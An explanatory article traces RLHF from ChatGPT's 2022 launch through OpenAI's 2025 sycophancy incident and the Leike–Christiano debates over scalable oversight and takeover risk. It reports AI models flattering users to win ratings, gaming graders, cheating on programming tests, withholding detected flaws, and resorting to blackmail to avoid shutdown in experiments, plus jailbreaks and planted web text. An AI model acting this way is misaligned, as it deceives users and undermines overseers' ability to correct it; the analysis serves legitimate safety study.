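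Later researchers found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still builds on the 2022 curve and notes that Gao and colleagues found no equally clear law for the amount of preference data.

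### The decision to release

OpenAI nearly shelved ChatGPT. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn that testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about (*The inside story of ChatGPT*, 2023). The company tried building expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data. Kahn described the release of ChatGPT as almost a Hail Mary.

Schulman remembered the testers' impressions as positive. The numbers in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) are consistent with both accounts. About 50 friends and family members had access, and Fedus recalled that roughly 10% used it every day. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

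Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for a more polished product. Schulman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pushed for an early release, and Schulman made the final decision with two weeks left in November. The team canceled its Thanksgiving plans and concentrated on red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Leike said that everybody at OpenAI tried to break the model, and outside groups did the same.

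OpenAI judged the risk by comparison with models it had already released. Agarwal told Heaven that testing turned up unwanted answers, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced, which seemed acceptable for a "research preview". Schulman was most worried about made-up facts. He thought ChatGPT would be ready if it was more accurate and safer than InstructGPT and other available models, and the team's "limited evaluations" found it "a bit more factual and safe". This is a much weaker claim than the "substantial reductions" in the launch post, though the post may have used a different baseline.

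This was a reasonable test of the model's answers, but it did not account for how many people would read them. Developers had been using GPT-3.5 through the API, while ChatGPT was free to anyone with an account. The team did not expect a large audience. In an internal poll that The Verge described, most employees guessed 10,000 to 50,000 users. According to a press account that Willison (2023) quoted, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realize the launch had happened.

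### The first months

Users in Japan crashed the servers within hours of ChatGPT's launch, and it passed a million users in five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and called it the fastest-growing consumer app in history (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million. The UBS estimate was based on web-traffic data, which showed about 13 million visitors a day, and it may be too high. The Verge put the total two months after launch at more than 30 million.

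Fedus said the private test had given the team some confidence, but none of the four people Heaven interviewed had expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Schulman had also underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and he thought better choices in collecting the training data could have lessened the problem.

Users soon found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its training was meant to prevent. With the right wording, they could get ChatGPT to write malware that steals credit card numbers. The team had known that jailbreaks were possible. It added the ones it found to the data for training and testing later versions. It also had one chatbot attack another and trained on the attacks that worked. Leike expected these steps to make jailbreaking much harder, but was unsure whether they would ever stop it entirely.

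The team also began correcting ChatGPT's wordiness within weeks of the launch, after users complained. The labelers had not provided this correction, since their preference for long answers had helped cause the problem. But users have biases too, and in 2025 OpenAI made the mistake of training too directly on their feedback.

### The flattering update of 2025

By then OpenAI had substantially changed its 2022 training method. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, it had published a description of how its models should behave, as guidance for researchers and labelers, and said it would explore having models learn from the document directly. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the newer training. Models still begin by imitating good answers, some of which are now written by existing models. Reinforcement learning then combines rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety,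 following the Model Spec, and being liked by users. The reward for correctness addresses the lack of a "source of truth" in 2022, at least where OpenAI can check the answer.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

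The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

In a made-up example, a frank answer scores 2.0 on the main reward and 1.0 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 1.5 and 2.0. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the frank answer wins by 1.70 to 1.65. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 1.70 to 1.60, so training favors flattery even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main reward.

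In its post-mortem, OpenAI did not publish the weights or test each change separately, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI said could make sycophancy worse in some cases. The user ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but they have not been shown to be its only cause.

Ryan Lowe, who had led the InstructGPT effort and since left OpenAI, found it interesting that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up data. In comments collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called using such data at all "risky". The paid labelers of 2022 had written instructions and researchers to consult, while users clicking a button have neither and are often judging answers about their own ideas or decisions.

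OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other behavior tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the update. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well in it. Afterward, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems, even when results from user trials look good.

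## Was ChatGPT a success for alignment research? What the team and its critics said

The alignment team worked on products partly to learn from them. The InstructGPT paper argued that improving models already in use shows researchers which methods work and which fail. It also acknowledged that this work does not address the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. After ChatGPT's release, researchers argued over how useful those lessons were and whether the team had done harm by speeding up AI development.

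### The team's three-step plan

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, OpenAI published an alignment strategy by Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The company planned to train models with human feedback, as it had done with InstructGPT, then train models to help people judge AI systems' work, and eventually train models to do alignment research.

Leike, Schulman and Wu did not expect RLHF to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They valued it as a building block for later methods. They wrote that aligning the API models was much easier than aligning AGI, because people could check most of the tasks and the models were not smarter than their supervisors. There was already some evidence for the second step, using models to help people evaluate work. When a model wrote critical comments on summaries, people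 found 50% more flaws on average.

The last step depended on a model capable enough to speed up alignment research and safe enough to trust with it. The three acknowledged that such a model might not exist, since even the least capable model that could help might be too dangerous if misaligned.

Leike defended the strategy on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Part of his evidence was that labelers had preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Leike wrote that he would have been amazed by a gain equivalent to even a fivefold increase in model size. He concluded that large language models could become much better aligned with little extra training.

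Leike's main argument for the later steps was that judging work is easier than producing it. His example was the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review. Even so, two committees in an experiment agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of papers. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree on a mistake. Leike himself noted that work designed to deceive a reviewer may be far harder to judge. For instance, an AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it.

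The same essay uses ChatGPT as an example of a project that researchers can improve by trial and error. They can change the data or the training method and measure whether people like the answers better. Leike called this measure imperfect and expected models to learn at some point to fool the people judging them.

Leike was similarly measured about ChatGPT's success. In March 2023 he told Heaven that it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. He said OpenAI had made it "more aligned with what humans want to do with it", citing its conversational style, its attempts to be helpful and its easily accessible chat interface. An interface can bring a model to more people without changing how well it acts on their intentions, so Leike was counting some good product design as alignment. He also said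 that ChatGPT "fails a lot" and that he did not feel the team had solved these problems.

### Why Leike expected RLHF to stop working

RLHF relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. In 2023, Leike told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that people could mostly do this for ChatGPT's tasks because the tasks were not very complex, but that they would no longer be able to as models took on work that people understood less well.

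He gave the example of a model that writes code. Labelers catch some bugs and miss others, so a model trained on their ratings learns to avoid "the kind of mistakes that humans would find". A model that has learned to avoid all bugs will get the same ratings as one that has learned to avoid only noticeable ones. The two behave differently only where people cannot check, which is where a hidden security flaw would do the most damage.

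The team's answer was scalable oversight. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described its simplest form, a second model that criticizes the first one's work. A person can confirm a bug the critic points out much more easily than they can search a whole program for bugs. People can therefore also train the critic with ordinary RLHF, then use it to help supervise the model that writes the code.

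Filan objected that this might only move the problem to the critic. If people reward critiques that sound convincing, the critic may learn to sound convincing, and people who rely on it will get better at finding things that only look like flaws. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and wanted to measure it. In one test, researchers train one copy of a model to tell flawed work from sound work, ask another copy to write critiques, and compare the two. Suppose the first copy recognizes 80 of 100 flawed programs but the critic explains the flaw in only 60. Then there are at least 20 programs where the model could detect a flaw but didn't report it.

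In his December 2022 essay, Leike reported that this gap was surprisingly small in the team's experiments, which he took as a good sign. However, it did not shrink in larger models, which worried him. The test also cannot reveal flaws that neither copy recognizes.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a dedicated team for this program, called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then and aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by mid-2027.

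### Christiano's separation of alignment from products

Christiano, who had started the RLHF work at OpenAI, worried that people would judge alignment research by the chatbots it produced. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), published the month after ChatGPT's launch, he defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. He considered whether a chatbot should discuss politics or write sexual content a separate decision, which companies can make differently once they have the technical means.

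He feared that companies would use alignment methods to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" and present these as the field's successes. People who disliked the systems might then turn against alignment, including work meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%.

One reader suggested that OpenAI should tell users that ChatGPT was aligned to raters the company had selected, so that frustrated users would blame the company rather than the idea of steering a model. Another pointed out that the ability to steer AI could concentrate power among a few developers. Christiano replied that people who dislike how AI empowers their opponents should oppose AI development itself, because hoping that nobody can control AI is a poor safeguard.

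Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, accepted the point about a backlash but objected to treating work on existential risk as separate from work on present systems. Christiano's position was compatible with this objection, since he thought current models were useful for testing alignment methods. He distinguished developing a method from deciding what a product should be allowed to do.

A month later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he considered whether RLHF research had been worthwhile. He argued that it is hard to persuade others to work on the failures of RLHF before anyone has built it. Building it, he said, also shows which of the predicted failures are real and gives researchers practice in turning theory into working systems. But he rejected the "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. He thought researchers had to show that each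 project addressed an important failure, such as a model giving wrong answers that people cannot easily check.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and had been wrong by about a factor of 100. Most of the work meant to build on RLHF did not go well even with GPT-3. He therefore thought the best argument against the project's impact was that researchers could have waited for larger models, when others would have developed RLHF anyway.

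### The argument over $10 billion

Christiano also claimed in his essay that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitation learning worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. For two years he had argued that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He now estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF.

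Habryka thought RLHF was more flexible than supervised training and better at stopping a model from saying controversial things, which he considered the main failing of earlier chatbots. He also doubted that another company would soon have done the same. He said Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had its own RLHF system, and he did not count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

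One of his premises, that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, was wrong because ChatGPT started from the stronger GPT-3.5. Christiano pointed this out, and thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. He also attributed ChatGPT's impact to OpenAI training it to talk directly to users, making it much easier to reach, and releasing it when few people realized how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Another commenter thought people were excited because the chat interface was convenient and free.

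The two then tried to agree on the size of the effect. Habryka guessed that total AI investment was $200–500 billion a year, counting spending inside large technology companies. Christiano had not realized that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and said he would probably agree to an increase of $10 billion by that definition, or 2–5%. He estimated that an increase this large would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

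Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He guessed that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much, dollar for dollar, as other AI spending, because a good part of it would be aimed more directly at AGI. He also worried about the number of companies in the race, since regulation would be harder once both Google and Microsoft had committed to it.

These figures are guesses, and they depend heavily on the total. A third commenter thought the major companies could usefully spend only about $50 billion combined in 2023. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 20%, and Christiano's calculation would no longer apply. Christiano also thought that even without ChatGPT, the public would have realized what language models could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, so ChatGPT mostly made investment happen earlier.

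Christiano also argued that if developers hold back useful systems, people will underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly when they find out. He expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had models close to the dangerous level, so he thought a sudden jump at that stage would be worse than steady progress beforehand. The argument holds only if faster progress later would cancel most of the earlier delay, which Christiano expected but did not support further. In a footnote he added much later, he guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

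### What reinforcement learning added

Christiano and Habryka disagreed partly about a fact: how much better does a model become when developers add reinforcement learning to supervised training?

The academic tests by Ye and colleagues seem to support Christiano's view, since text-davinci-003, trained with PPO, did no better overall than text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training. But these tests measured accuracy on fixed questions, not how well a model converses. OpenAI said that it generally used the best datasets available when it trained each model, so the two may have differed in their data as well as their training method. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a model's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to its behavior when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave.

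OpenAI's own experiments give a cleaner comparison, because the researchers started from the same base models and asked people which answers they preferred. In the InstructGPT paper, labelers preferred the supervised models to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and the PPO models to both. In the earlier summarization work, a model trained on human feedback also did better than one ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

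So reinforcement learning did more than imitation to produce answers people liked. But the PPO models also benefited from tens of thousands of rankings that the supervised models never received, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. In InstructGPT's case, PPO also undid some of the reduction in made-up facts that supervised training had achieved.

These results count against Christiano's remark that imitation works nearly as well, if he meant copying answers that people wrote. They are weaker evidence against his claim that OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on good dialogues, because those could include a model's own best replies, selected by labelers. FeedME worked this way, and some commenters counted it as a form of RLHF because it also trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. By that definition, Christiano's alternative to RLHF was partly RLHF itself.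 OpenAI never published a comparison of ChatGPT with a version trained only with supervised learning, which would have come closest to settling the matter.

Comparing ChatGPT with text-davinci-003 gives a rough idea of how much the interface mattered. Text-davinci-003 came out days before ChatGPT and was also trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, but only ChatGPT became a mass product. One commenter found the two roughly equal in quality. Reinforcement learning was therefore probably not enough to make a model popular, though it may have been necessary. Another commenter, who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT much better from the first day.

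Habryka thought the missing comparison was Sydney, as users called the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney became notorious for hostile replies, and Habryka considered it commercially unviable. He took it as an example of what a company gets from supervised training without RLHF.

This is weak evidence, because his account of how Microsoft trained Sydney came from guesses by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing used a next-generation model that Microsoft had customized for search, with "advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5". Sydney also read web pages, where users planted text to influence it. One participant noted that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not, which points to poor supervised training rather than a limit of the method. Another suggested that RLHF might improve a model's good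 answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones. That would reconcile the similar benchmark scores with Habryka's view of what companies need before releasing a product, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

Another criticism applies whether or not RLHF increased investment. RLHF trains a model to stop doing things that look bad, so it may remove the visible signs of a fault without fixing the fault. Developers would then feel safer than they should and stop looking for a deeper solution.

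Christiano accepted that some things look fine but are bad. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or train a model with deliberately weak judges and have stronger judges inspect the result. The second experiment produces the failure critics worry about, a model that misleads its supervisors, but lets the stronger judges catch it. He also doubted that developers without RLHF would look for deeper solutions, and thought they would more likely try "a thousand other hacks" first.

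His answer works well for a laboratory, where researchers can arrange to have better judges available, but a company releasing a product may not have them. When OpenAI tested its flattering 2025 update, for instance, it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that had rewarded the flattery. The public noticed within days, but flattery is easy to recognize, unlike an error in a long piece of code or a scientific argument.

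Christiano took most seriously the objection that training AI on human evaluations can never work for very capable systems, however much researchers improve it. If that were true, he wrote, most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF would be illusory. He did not think the critics had shown that it was true. Their arguments mostly concerned systems beyond human level, and it was unclear how far beyond. He considered it an open empirical question whether a model would learn to behave well only until it could safely stop, and he thought existing arguments could not justify 90% confidence that it would.

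### Leike and Christiano in 2026

By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company, and was more optimistic about alignment than ever. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that it "increasingly looks solvable". Early in 2025 he had been nervous, because companies were using much more reinforcement learning and some of the resulting models lied, cheated on programming tests or, in experiments, resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

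His optimism rested largely on automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits between May and November 2025. After the company added training aimed at behavior like blackmail, the rate of such behavior in tests fell to essentially zero. A model may behave well because it recognizes a test, but Leike reported that when Anthropic removed data that had made one model more likely to recognize tests, the model suspected tests less often and also behaved better. This makes it less likely that recognizing tests explains the improvement, though Leike called the audits very imperfect and was judging his own company's work.

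Leike described all of this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. His team had spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight, the second step of the 2022 strategy, which was meant to take over where RLHF fails. It had still made little progress on tasks that are both hard and difficult to grade. The third step was further along, with Anthropic's model Claude writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and doing most of its transcript reading.

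One reader objected to relying on that third step. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same ones. Small errors of judgment could then affect a whole research program with nobody independent to notice them.

Christiano became more alarmed over the same period. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and researchers to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He opened by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people would be unable to stop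 them. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). In 2022 he had estimated the total risk of catastrophe at 10–20%.

According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), his explanation was about the kind of training he had helped to start. Developers reward models for getting high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. This gap made ChatGPT wordy in 2022, but it is far more dangerous in a system that can act on its own and understands how people will grade it.

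Christiano said in an interview that month that better grading would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarized the remaining hope as AI systems working out the solution themselves while AI progress accelerates. Leike was counting on much the same thing, but he expected the transition to be gradual enough for researchers to adapt their safeguards. Christiano thought that without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. He wanted the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.
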